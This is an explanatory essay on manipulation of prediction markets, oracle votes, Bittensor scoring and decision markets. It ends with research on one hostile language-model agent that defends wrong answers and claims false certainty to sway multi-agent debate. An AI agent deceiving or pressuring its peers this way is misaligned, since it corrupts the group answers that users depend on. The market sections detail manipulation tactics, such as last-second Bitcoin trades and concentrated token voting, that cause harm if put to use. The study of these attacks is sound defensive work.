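A trader who spends money to push a price away from its correct value creates a chance for others to profit by correcting it. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) uses this to argue that manipulators can make prices more accurate. In its model, a manipulator wants the price to be near a target that the other traders are unsure of. They adjust for the average target, so that average has no effect on the price. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because informed traders then earn more. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Hanson's blog, compares manipulators to "noise traders", whose trades have nothing to do with what the contract is worth.

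Suppose it costs 15 to research an event whose true chance is 50 per cent. If the price is already close to 50, the research isn't worth paying for. If traders suspect that a manipulator has pushed the price to 80, the research could lead to a trade with an expected gain of 22.3. Enough such research might make the price more accurate than it would have been without the manipulator.

However, this result depends on the other traders expecting the manipulation. If they know that a candidate's supporters usually push the price up by five points, they can subtract five, but if they have no reason to suspect a push, it looks like new information. The result also concerns average accuracy over many possible targets, so the error in any one market can still be large.

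Correcting the price also requires a trader who can find out the truth and has the money to act on it. With b at 100, a trader who can risk only 10 can move the price only from 80 to 72 per cent, however good its evidence. And correcting the price is profitable only if the manipulator can't also change the outcome. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) models contracts whose holders can change the outcome, because the contracts settle on an asset price that traders can move.

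### Experiments

Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in a laboratory in 2006. Participants traded an asset that could pay one of three amounts. Half of them knew one of the two amounts it would not pay, and the other half knew the other, so their combined information identified the payout. In some sessions, certain traders earned a bonus that rose with the median price. The other traders allowed for this bias, but they knew which way the manipulators wanted to move the price, as Hanson and Oprea's theory requires.

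Field evidence is less reassuring. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran a randomized experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users trade a currency that, at the time, could be converted only into donations to charity. In a third of the markets, on average, they bought "yes" until the price rose by 5 percentage points. In another third they bought "no" until it fell by 5, and they left the rest alone. No bet cost more than the equivalent of two dollars.

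The bets created a gap of 10 points between the first two groups. The gap shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. More than half of the bets' effect on the price therefore remained after two months, even though the bets were random and contained no information.

Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests why other traders didn't completely undo the bets. Traders who dislike risk limit how much they bet against a price they consider wrong. In a simulation with 11 traders who had different beliefs and ignored the price when forming them, the price still moved only about 40 per cent of the way back to its earlier level. Traders may also treat the price as evidence, and if they all adopted it as their own belief, it would not move back at all.

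The differences between markets fit this explanation. After a week, prices had gone 47 per cent of the way back on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, compared with 23 per cent on other questions. They had gone 33 per cent of the way back in markets with many traders and 17 per cent in markets with few. Neither difference was quite significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and busier markets may differ in other ways.

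The effect also appeared in a follow-up with real money. Rasooly and Rozzi placed bets that moved prices by 4 points in 110 Manifold markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. The bets cost $15.72 on average. Prices in the "yes" group stayed above those in the "no" group on each of the six days after the bets. Among markets with recent trading, prices recovered at similar rates in the two experiments.

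The markets were small, averaging 27 traders in the main experiment and 14 in the follow-up. The pushes were also small, which may have made them believable. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a sudden jump of 40 points would attract more opposition, but that a manipulator who made repeated small bets could do better than they did. They also expect that a push of a given size would last longer in a very large market, where reversing it takes more money, though nobody has run that experiment.

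Manipulators can do harm even if they fail to move the price. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, asked people acting as managers to make decisions with the help of a market. The managers relied too little on the prices when manipulators were present, and suspicion of manipulation led to worse decisions even when there was none. So even if manipulators improve accuracy, as Hanson and Oprea describe, the people relying on the market might not benefit.

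### A large trader among followers

For markets too big to experiment on, researchers have turned to simulation. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026), 100 well-informed traders bet on an election alongside one large trader who always values the contract too highly. If the other traders are right on average and don't copy the price, it settles at an error of

error in price = large trader's share of the money × error in its valuation

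If traders are Kelly bettors, the market price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. A trader with 40 per cent of the money who overvalues the contract by 10 points therefore raises the price by 4 points.

Smart and colleagues concluded that a large trader needs about 40 per cent of the money, or 67 times the average trader's budget, to cause a meaningful error. However, the trader in their simulation overestimated the probability by only 10 points. By the same formula, a trader with 10 per cent of the money who bets as if a 50 per cent chance were a certainty raises the price by 5 points. The 40 per cent figure is therefore not a general safety threshold, and Smart and colleagues note that it would change with other settings.

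In a further test, the other traders herded, moving their own valuations towards the price. Weak or moderate herding hardly changed how quickly the price recovered from a disturbance. When the other traders relied on the price alone, it recovered slowly and swung back and forth. The pricing error also lasted longer when traders were slow to take in new information.

Well-informed traders earned more when the large trader was present, as Hanson and Oprea's argument predicts. But the simulation fixes how much each trader knows, so it can't show whether those profits would pay for better research. Contracts in a real election market also pay out only after the vote, so the large trader may not take its losses until then. In the meantime, it can keep its share of the money, and with it much of its influence.

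### Large bets on Polymarket

In the autumn of 2024, prediction markets put Donald Trump's chance of winning the US presidency 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the leading poll-based models did. A French trader had bet $45 million on Trump on the blockchain-based exchange Polymarket, and Smart and colleagues describe the bet as temporarily raising Trump's odds. The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested to the *Wall Street Journal* that manipulation probably explained the high price. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) reports that Sethi withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, after the trader's identity and motive became known.

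A confident trader and a manipulator may place identical orders. If the confident trader has good evidence, their influence on the price is deserved, because the market exists to collect such evidence. If they are overconfident, their influence is undue, but they aren't manipulating the market. Trump's victory doesn't show which of these describes the French trader, because Trump could easily have won even if his chance was only 50 per cent.

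The way a trader buys gives some indication of whether they want to make a profit or raise the price. A trader who wants profit tries not to move the price, because every increase makes the shares they still want to buy more expensive, while one who wants a higher price gains from buying quickly when few others are trading. But an honest trader may also buy quickly, for example to act on news before others do.

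A trader might manipulate a market's price to influence news coverage. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) matched 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025 to news articles that quoted the odds. They found 44,976 times when heavy one-sided trading moved a price by at least 5 points. In the following days, articles cited that market's odds about 33 per cent more often than usual. They don't infer that any of these moves was manipulation, and the same news may have caused both the trading and the coverage.

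Ibrahim and Zaki also estimated how much it costs to move a price by 5 points and have a news article quote the market within a week. They divided the cost of the move by the chance of a citation, so if a move costs $20,000 and one in 40 leads to a citation, the estimate is $800,000. Their estimates were between $0.7 million and $1 million for both obscure and prominent markets, because journalists rarely quote the markets that are cheap to move. They therefore regard the few prominent markets as the main concern.

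These sums are the amounts traded, and the expected loss may be much smaller because the buyer receives contracts that may pay out or can be resold. In the scoring-rule example, the trader paid 91.6 but expected to lose only 22.3.

### Position limits

An exchange can limit how much each trader may bet, much as a designer can cap the weights in an ensemble. A trader with 1 per cent of the money can't move the price by more than one point under the simulation's formula. Smart and colleagues suggest considering such limits where an exchange can enforce them, though enforcement may be difficult if one person can trade through several accounts.

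A limit on bet size also restricts the traders who would correct a false price. PredictIt, a US exchange, allowed each trader to bet at most $850 per contract in 2024. Crane and Strumpf compared its forecasts of the presidential race with those of other markets and models, using the average daily Brier score, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Four markets without such a cap | 0.166 to 0.185 |
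| PredictIt | 0.219 |
| Three poll-based models | 0.241 to 0.252 |

The capped market scored worse than the uncapped ones, but all these scores depend on the result of one election. Because Trump won, a forecaster that gave him a 53 per cent chance every day would score 0.221, and one that gave him 58 per cent would score 0.176 (lower is better). The ranking mostly reflects which forecasters gave Trump the highest chance. If somebody had raised his price on Polymarket without evidence, Polymarket's score would have improved.

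Crane and Strumpf have other evidence that betting limits matter. On PredictIt in 2016, registered Democrats placed 36 per cent of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans 58 per cent, which suggests that many traders backed the candidate they liked. On Kalshi, a large US exchange without PredictIt's cap, people who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93 per cent of the volume in 2024, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of their home areas. Crane and Strumpf argue that a tight limit keeps traders who want only profit from betting enough to set the price. But the comparison covers different elections and measures political leanings differently, and Kalshi supplied its own trading data.

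Even without the cap, a market with little money in it can be inaccurate. Kalshi's contracts on 24 races for the House of Representatives attracted less than $250,000 in total. Their Brier score was 0.241, worse than the 0.192 for FiveThirtyEight's model.

A fixed dollar limit on bets can give the least protection in markets where manipulation is cheapest. The largest bet in Rasooly and Rozzi's real-money experiment cost $175, so an $850 cap would have allowed all of their attempts to move prices. In Polymarket's presidential market, which handled about $3.6 billion in trades, the same cap would have prevented a $45 million bet, but also any bet large enough to oppose it, so correcting the price would have been left to thousands of small traders.

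## Can a participant change the result by which everyone is scored?

A trader who pushes a price to a false level normally expects to lose money at settlement. If the trader can also change the official outcome to match that price, the trade makes a profit instead.

Proper scoring rules have the same weakness. In the rain gauge example from the first section, a forecaster that keeps the gauge dry and reports a zero per cent chance of rain receives a quadratic penalty of 0, while an honest rival that reported 70 per cent receives 0.49. Nobody can detect the fraud from the score, because the false report matches the record perfectly.

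An honest forecaster with belief q expects a penalty of q(1 − q), which is largest at 50 per cent and shrinks as the event becomes more certain either way. A forecaster that can influence the event therefore gains by making it more predictable, even if that means making something bad certain to happen. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) mentions "principal-aligned" scoring rules, which reward only actions that help whoever asked for the forecast. These rules require the designer to know which outcomes are desirable, and they don't stop anyone from falsifying the record.

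### A five-minute bet on Bitcoin

On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays one dollar if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. A new one opens every five minutes. At first, each contract settled on a single price reading at the start and another at the end, both from Chainlink, a service that supplies outside data to blockchains.

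Chainlink combines prices from many exchanges and takes medians, which limit the effect of a single false report. But a large purchase on Binance, the biggest exchange, moves the real price. Traders who profit from price differences quickly spread the change to other exchanges, and honest sources then report the new price.

Suppose a trader buys 10,000 "up" shares for 5 cents each, or $500 in total, when "down" looks almost certain to win. If buying Bitcoin in the last seconds gives "up" a one-in-three chance, the shares are worth about $3,300 on average. The trader then profits on average if the Bitcoin trades lose less than $2,800. Dai and colleagues found that about 105,000 shares traded in the median contract, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance in the same five minutes. However, a manipulator has to outweigh only the last few seconds of that Bitcoin trading, and the median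 price change over five minutes was less than 0.07 per cent.

After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance jumped in the last ten seconds of each period. The ratio of this imbalance to that in the rest of the period was about 50 per cent higher than before Polymarket offered any such contracts. In the 6 per cent of periods when the contract was still priced near even, the jump was about 3.9 times as large as in the others. Bitcoin's price then reversed about a quarter of its move within ten seconds in the near-even periods, and a tenth in the others. Real news would have had a lasting effect on the price.

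To estimate who profited, Dai and colleagues took three steps:

1. For each period, they divided the imbalance in the last ten seconds by the typical ten-second imbalance earlier in the period.
2. They labelled the top tenth of periods by this ratio "manipulated". These were 1,613 of 16,073 periods, and the imbalance at the end was at least 16 times the typical one.
3. They labelled a wallet a "manipulator" if it traded in at least five of those periods and made at least $2,000 in them overall.

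| Group | Profit in "manipulated" periods | Profit in other periods |
|---|---|---|
| 821 "manipulators" | $8.2 million | $0.1 million |
| 227 market makers | −$0.6 million | $3.1 million |
| About 242,000 others | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

These sums cover about two months. The large trades at the end of a period often seemed to decide the result. When the market put one side's chance at 90 per cent or more ten seconds before the end, that side lost 1 per cent of the time in normal periods and 34 per cent of the time when such trades pushed against it.

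### How strong is the evidence?

The $8.2 million figure depends on the third step, which chose wallets by their profits. That step guarantees that the chosen group made money in the suspicious periods, and some of the 243,000 wallets would pass the test through luck or good information. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't observe intent. The Binance records don't identify traders, so they can't show that the owners of these wallets placed the Bitcoin orders. The total is best read as what the most successful traders won in suspicious periods, before fees and any losses on those orders.

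The stronger evidence of manipulation is that the pushes began with the contract, were concentrated where they could change the result, and partly reversed immediately afterwards. The high rate of upsets is weaker evidence, because a large last-second trade can overturn a close result whatever its motive.

Hedging by market makers, meaning buying Bitcoin to offset the risk of contracts they had sold, seems unlikely to explain the trades. A contract that is almost certain to win or lose hardly responds to small changes in Bitcoin's price, so there is little to hedge, yet pushes overturned the expected results of such contracts a third of the time. The market makers' exposure also built up gradually, while the Bitcoin trades came in a burst at the end.

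Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same settlement rule but showed only a 7 per cent jump in the final imbalance and no reversal. Dai and colleagues' model predicts this difference. Over a longer period, Bitcoin's price has more time to move away from its starting level, so a push of a given size is less likely to change the result.

Polymarket then switched to settling the five-minute contract on a 30-second average price from August 7, 2026, and on a 60-second average from August 14. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much as before.

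| | Single reading, May 20 to August 6 | 60-second average, August 14 to October 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in the final imbalance, compared with before the contracts existed | 30% | 13% |
| Upsets when a push opposed a side priced at 90% or more | 27% | 2.5% |
| Upsets in normal periods at the same odds | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| "Manipulated"-period profit of 921 wallets chosen from the first window | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

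The fall in profits is the weakest evidence, though it looks the most dramatic. Dai and colleagues chose the 921 wallets for their success in the first window, so any success due to luck would have disappeared in the second, and only 323 of the wallets were still trading. The fall in upsets doesn't depend on how the wallets were chosen. Publicity may also have contributed to these falls, because Bloomberg reported the findings about three weeks before the change. A manipulator could still push the price for the whole minute, but Dai and colleagues found little sign that anyone did this.

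### When token holders decide what happened

Averaging works when a market settles on a price, but many markets settle on a question that someone has to interpret. On Polymarket, a proposer posts a deposit and submits an answer to UMA, a blockchain system for establishing outcomes. The answer stands unless somebody disputes it in time. Holders of UMA's token vote on any disputes that remain, and their votes are weighted by the tokens they have staked. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1 per cent.

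Votes stay secret until polling ends, and DL News reports that those who voted with the minority pay a penalty. The penalty is meant to discourage careless or false votes, but it also falls on voters who are right when the majority is wrong. Suppose the penalty is 10 tokens, and a voter is sure that the right answer is no but thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the majority will say yes. Voting no would cost that voter 7 tokens on average, and voting yes would cost 3. *SoK* (2025), a review of blockchain prediction markets, explains that the system often works because the truth is the obvious answer for voters to agree on. It can fail if they expect large token holders to back a different answer.

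In March 2025, Polymarket users could bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. The market, which had about $7 million in trading, settled as yes, although according to *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), no qualifying agreement existed. ForkLog relayed an allegation that one holder had cast 5 million tokens, a quarter of the votes, through three accounts. A quarter isn't a majority, so others must also have voted yes, either because they believed it was correct or because they expected it to win. According to *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution*, published by Web3 Is Going Just Great, Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds.

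A larger dispute that summer is harder to judge. In a market with $242 million in trading, people bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. After he appeared in an outfit that many news outlets called a suit, proposers answered yes, but UMA's voters rejected this. The final vote was 93 per cent for no, according to PolymarketGuide's independent guide, *Market Resolution and Response*. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports claims of manipulation both when the answer was yes and when it became no. UMA had already decided in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit. Voters may have followed that precedent, followed the largest holders or simply agreed that the answer was no, and the vote count can't show which.

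Some voters have also bet on the results they vote on. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60 per cent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct stake in the result. The ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes. One voter who admitted voting on his own bets argued that people without bets know too little to judge.

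UMA's designers intended that buying enough tokens to control a vote would cost more than an attacker could gain. But the attacker still owns the tokens after the vote. Suppose someone with $10 million of tokens can win $2 million by swinging a vote. The attack loses money only if penalties and a fall in the token's price cost them more than $2 million. Winning the vote also spares them the penalty for being in the minority.

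### What changed after the 2025 disputes

In August 2025, UMA's token holders approved a system that lets Polymarket restrict who may propose answers. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reported that the first list had 37 addresses, including those of employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) says incorrect proposals fell by 59 per cent and disputes by 68 per cent in the first month, compared with August. By November, 177 addresses qualified, and the standard was at least five proposals in six months with 95 per cent accuracy.

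The change addressed careless proposals. It might have prevented the premature yes in the Ukraine market, but anyone can still raise a dispute and the token vote is still final. By mid-May 2026, more markets had gone to arbitration that year (over 1,150) than in all of 2025. Polymarket had also grown, so this doesn't show that the list failed. In *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, Vigna (July 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that the process was still open to manipulation.

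Liu and colleagues propose that, after the vote, anyone who thinks the result is wrong could post a deposit and ask for a second review. If the reviewer agreed, those who voted for the wrong answer would lose their stakes, which would compensate the traders they had harmed. The system would accept a disputed market only if controlling the vote required staking at least as much as an attacker could gain. The attacker with $10 million at stake would then risk all of it to win $2 million.

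In a simulation based on past Polymarket and UMA data, rewards of at most about $120 per market attracted enough voters for 99 per cent of the accepted markets, under ordinary assumptions about the cost of checking the facts. The proposal still needs a reviewer everyone trusts, but only for appeals.

### Bittensor and copied scores

In Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people to run AI models, the scores participants give determine the result, rather than an outside event. The network consists of "subnets", each devoted to a task such as answering prompts. "Miners" do the task and "validators" score their work. The network takes the median of the validators' scores, weighted by stake (the tokens each validator has locked up or attracted from others), and cuts back scores that stray too far from it. The combined scores determine the miners' pay, and validators earn more when their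 scores are close to the median.

A validator can therefore earn money by predicting the consensus without testing the miners. Suppose validators A, B and C have equal stakes, so the consensus is the middle score. In this simplified version of the payment rule, each validator receives 10 tokens, minus one for every 0.01 between its score and the consensus, but never less than zero. Testing a miner costs 2 tokens.

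| Situation | Scores from A, B and C | Consensus | A's profit | C's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three test a miner whose true quality is 0.70 | 0.66, 0.72, 0.77 | 0.72 | 2 | 3 |
| C sees the other scores and copies | 0.66, 0.72, 0.70 | 0.70 | 4 | 10 |
| Quality falls to 0.40, and C submits an old score | 0.38, 0.41, 0.70 | 0.41 | 5 | 0 |
| Quality falls to 0.40, and B and C submit an old score | 0.38, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | −2 | 10 |

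In the second row, C does best by submitting last. Any score C gives between A's and B's will be the median, so C gets full pay without doing the work.

A commit-and-reveal procedure like UMA's takes away this advantage. Each validator submits a sealed score that it can't change, and everyone opens their scores after the deadline. C can then copy only scores from earlier rounds. Copying old scores works badly when miners' quality changes, as in the third row, but if quality is stable, last round's consensus is still an excellent guess. The procedure also fails if validators share their scores privately. And if copiers hold more than half the stake, as in the fourth row, the old score becomes the new consensus and the honest validator loses money for reporting the change.

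How easily a few participants could gain such a majority depends on how the stake is distributed. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined records of 121,567 wallets in all 64 active subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In most subnets, fewer than 2 per cent of wallets could together control 51 per cent of the stake, and in more than half, fewer than 1 per cent could. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held about 90 per cent of the stake.

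Stake also predicted rewards better than performance did. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| | Correlation of stake with reward | Correlation of performance with reward |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | About 0.50 |
| Miners | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

The network produces its own performance measures. A validator is scored on its agreement with the median, so a successful copier would score well, and validators score the miners. The results therefore show that money affected rewards more than the network's own measure of quality did, but they can't show how well rewards followed true quality. The percentages count wallets rather than people, and one person may own several. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, and their data end the day before Bittensor made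 a major change to how it values subnets.

They suggest tying pay more closely to performance and capping each wallet's stake at the level of the 88th percentile. In their data, the cap increased the number of wallets needed for a majority. Large holders could get around the cap by splitting their stake among several wallets.

### When the price chooses the action

In a decision market, traders influence the outcome because someone uses their prices to make a decision. Suppose a company choosing between two advertising campaigns runs one market on whether sales will reach a target if it picks campaign A, and another on the same question for campaign B. It then picks the campaign whose market has the higher price and cancels all trades in the other market, because nobody will find out how the rejected campaign would have done.

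A's price is 60 per cent and B's is 50. The last trader before the decision agrees with A's price but knows that B's true chance is only 20 per cent. The company pays her $1,000 times the amount by which she reduces the quadratic penalty. If she honestly lowers B to 20, the company picks A, where she changed nothing, and she earns nothing. If she also lowers A to 10, the company picks B. The false trade on A is cancelled, and her correction to B earns an average of

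$1,000 × (0.5 − 0.2)² = $90

The company's chance of reaching its target has fallen from 60 to 20 per cent. A later trader could restore A's price and expect a profit, so the manipulation works best just before the decision. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that always choosing the action that looks best can reward misreporting, whichever scoring rule the market uses.

Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues found a remedy in 2011. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) recounts that they showed honesty is strictly the best choice only if the decision is made at random, with some chance of every action. The company might pick the favoured campaign 99 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent. It then divides the trader's payment by the probability of the campaign it picked, so a payment on the 1 per cent option is multiplied by 100. On average,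 this cancels the effect of the probabilities, so each market counts in full whichever campaign the prices favour.

| Trader's report | Average profit if the company picks the higher price | Average profit with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: A at 60%, B at 20% | $0 | $90 |
| False: A at 10%, B at 20% | $90 | −$160 |

The false report now costs her an average of $250 in market A, more than the $90 she earns in market B.

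To keep reports honest, the company must sometimes choose an action it expects to be worse. With honest reports, picking B 1 per cent of the time lowers the chance of success from 60 to 59.6 per cent. That may be acceptable for an advertising campaign, but not for a decision about whether to evacuate a town. Lowering the probability of picking B makes bad choices rarer but the trader's possible gains and losses larger. At 1 per cent, if the company picks B, the honest trader gains $21,000 when the campaign fails and loses $39,000 when it succeeds. She also has to trust the company to follow the random draw.

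*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking instead for forecasts of a related outcome, or proxy, that can be observed whatever the company decides. The company can then always choose the action that looks best, though the quality of its decision depends on how closely the proxy is linked to the result it cares about. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* shows that a fixed rule can also work for choosing which borrowers get loans, as long as the people reporting on the borrowers are still uncertain whom the lender will choose.

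Random choice removes only the incentive that the score creates. If the agency behind campaign B would earn $50,000 from the contract, it could submit the same false report, lose $160 on average in the market and have a 99 per cent chance of getting the work.

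## Can one agent sway a group of language models in debate?

In multi-agent debate, language models read one another's answers and reasoning and revise their own, usually for a few rounds before a majority vote. They influence one another directly, whereas traders in a prediction market do so through the price. In some systems, a judge or a combining model makes the final decision, so an agent has to persuade only that model.

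A hostile agent can change the result of a vote by more than its own vote, because it can persuade other agents during the debate. Suppose four of seven agents start with the right answer, and the other three, one of them hostile, start with the same wrong answer. If they voted immediately, the right answer would win 4 to 3. If the hostile agent first persuades one of the four to switch, the wrong answer wins 4 to 3. If the debate continues for another round, the agent that switched will also defend the wrong answer and may persuade another agent.

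### What debate adds without a hostile agent

Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Yixuan Li proved in 2025 that debate among identical agents does not, on average, improve on a vote. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on Choi, Zhu and Li's model. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the agent's total count. After each round, every agent increases each answer's count by the number of agents that gave that answer.

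Suppose five agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. On average, three answer correctly and two don't. Each agent adds these answers to its counts, which become 6 and 4, so its chance of being right is still 60 per cent. In a particular debate, four agents may happen to be right, which raises the chance to 70 per cent, or only two, which lowers it to 50. These changes cancel out on average, so the chance is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is always its current value.

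The same model shows how much a hostile agent gains from discussion. If one of the five always gives the wrong answer, the others supply an average of 2.4 right answers per round at first. Their chance of being right falls to (3 + 2.4)/10, or 54 per cent, after one round of discussion, and to about 48 per cent after three. The chance that the majority is right falls too:

| Group | Immediate vote | Vote after one round of discussion |
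|---|---|---|
| Five honest agents | 68% | 67% |
| Four honest agents and one that is always wrong | 48% | 39% |

The hostile agent's own vote costs the group about 20 percentage points, and its effect on the others costs another 9.

Agents in this model only count answers, so they can't recognize a good argument. Real agents sometimes recognize one, but the benefit is often small. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 84.7 per cent on school mathematics after a debate and 90.8 per cent with an immediate vote. On graduate-level science, they scored 33.9 per cent after a debate and 33.5 per cent with an immediate vote.

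Debate gives agents a chance to revise their answers, which could improve accuracy even if they couldn't see one another's answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) therefore compared debate among ten agents with a control in which agents revised their answers alone and then voted. It tested three small models on difficult arithmetic and university-level questions. Revising alone was more accurate in all six comparisons, although the two differences for Llama-3.1-8B could have been due to chance. The largest difference was for Ministral-3-8B on arithmetic, which scored 48.3 per cent after revising alone and 20.7 per cent after debate. Ministral agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70 per cent of the time after reading their peers' answers. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone.

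Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran a similar comparison with three agents. Debate was about one percentage point more accurate than an initial vote in two models, and the gain in a third was too small to be certain. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than when agents revised alone. By the researchers' measure of how far the agents' errors coincided, three debaters counted as little more than one independent opinion. A unanimous vote after a debate is therefore much weaker evidence that the answer is right than a unanimous vote before it.

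### Weighting answers by confidence

One way to improve on equal counting is to ask agents how confident they are and give confident answers more weight. In Zhu and colleagues' version of the model, an answer stated with confidence w adds w to its count instead of one. Their theorem says that the agents' chance of being right then rises on average, under two conditions. The agents must be equally accurate, and each agent's confidence must track correctness:

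E[w × correct] / E[w] ≥ P(correct)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the left side is the share of the agent's confidence that goes to right answers. Suppose an agent is right 60 per cent of the time and states a confidence of 0.8 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. The share is

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.75

which is more than 0.6, so confidence helps. If the agent always states the same confidence, the share is exactly 0.6 and weighting adds nothing. The proof treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages, so the theorem is best read as an approximation that works when each round adds little to the existing counts.

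Now replace one of five such agents with one that is always wrong and always claims a confidence of 1. Taken alone, this agent satisfies the inequality, because both sides are zero. But it violates the condition of equal accuracy, and the inequality then fails for the group as a whole. The share of all the confidence that goes to right answers is

(4 × 0.48) / (4 × 0.64 + 1) = 0.54

This is below the honest agents' 60 per cent, so discussion now makes them less likely to be right. How much harm the false claim does depends on the honest agents' own confidence:

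| How answers count | Weight on the right answer: five honest agents | Four honest agents and one that is always wrong and certain |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 60% | 48% |
| By confidence, with honest agents at 0.8 when right and 0.4 when wrong | 75% | 54% |
| By confidence, with honest agents always at 0.6 | 60% | 42% |

Weighting answers by stated confidence still does better than counting them equally if the honest agents' confidence is informative, but otherwise it only gives more influence to whichever agent claims the most confidence.

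Small models' stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether they are right. When Ministral-3-8B debated the arithmetic problems in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, its agents stated an average confidence of 98.1 out of 100 but were right 14.4 per cent of the time. They were only 1.9 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Even before any discussion, between 78 and 96 per cent of the three models' confidence scores were exactly 100. A hostile agent gains little by claiming certainty in such a group, because almost every other agent already does. For the same reason, confidence weights do not help the group find the right answer.

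Zhu and colleagues trained two small models to state their confidence more accurately and to consider other agents' confidence. They also started each debate from a more varied set of answers. With both changes, Qwen scored 93.2 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 90.8 per cent for an immediate vote by the untrained model. But the training may have helped for reasons unrelated to confidence. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained only to pick the best answer, without stating any confidence, did about as well as the full method on school mathematics and graduate-level science. Each debate also used only honest copies of one model. In a group with several owners, an operator who trains its own agents not to overstate their confidence can't stop other owners' agents from claiming to be certain.

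### One hostile agent among three

In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) measured how one hostile agent affects honest ones. Three agents answered each question, then revised their answers four times. The main test used 262 difficult mathematics problems and Llama-3.1-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. In some groups, gpt-oss-120b replaced one Llama agent and either tried to answer correctly or was instructed to defend a wrong answer.

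They counted a revision as harmful if the new answer was wrong, even if the old one was wrong too. The three middle columns cover the first revision, and the last column gives the accuracy of the honest agents' final answers, not of a group vote.

| Group | Share of revisions that were harmful | Harmful revisions per 100 opportunities | Corrections per 100 opportunities | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
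| Three Llama agents | 89% | 11 | 1 | 42% |
| Two Llama agents, one honest gpt-oss | 35% | 15 | 27 | 71% |
| Two Llama agents, one hostile gpt-oss | 90% | 40 | 4 | 22% |

The Llama agents rarely changed their answers when they debated only one another. With the hostile agent in place of a third Llama, they made more than three times as many harmful revisions, a difference that the 89 and 90 per cent in the second column do not show. The one hostile agent halved the accuracy of the other two, from 44 per cent at the start to 34 after one revision and 22 at the end.

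The honest gpt-oss agent helped a great deal, but this doesn't show that diversity itself benefits groups. Gpt-oss-120b is newer and much better at mathematics than Llama-3.1-70B, so the Llama agents may simply have learned from a better peer.

The effects were smaller for other models. Nilayam and colleagues also asked how likely a different model would have to be hostile before bringing it in did more harm than good on average. They based their answer on the share of revisions that were harmful, which hardly registers the damage to the Llama agents. Applying the same formula to final accuracy gives very different thresholds:

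| Honest agents and task | Final accuracy: all alike | With an honest different model | With a hostile different model | Break-even chance of hostility, by harmful share | By final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% | 98% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% | 88% | 96% |
| Llama 1B, school mathematics | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% | 77% | 34% |

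For the Llama-3.1-70B agents, an honest newcomer adds 29.3 points and a hostile one removes 20.0, so the expected gain is zero when the chance of hostility is 29.3/(29.3 + 20.0), or 59 per cent. For the smallest model, a one-in-three chance is enough to cancel the expected gain.

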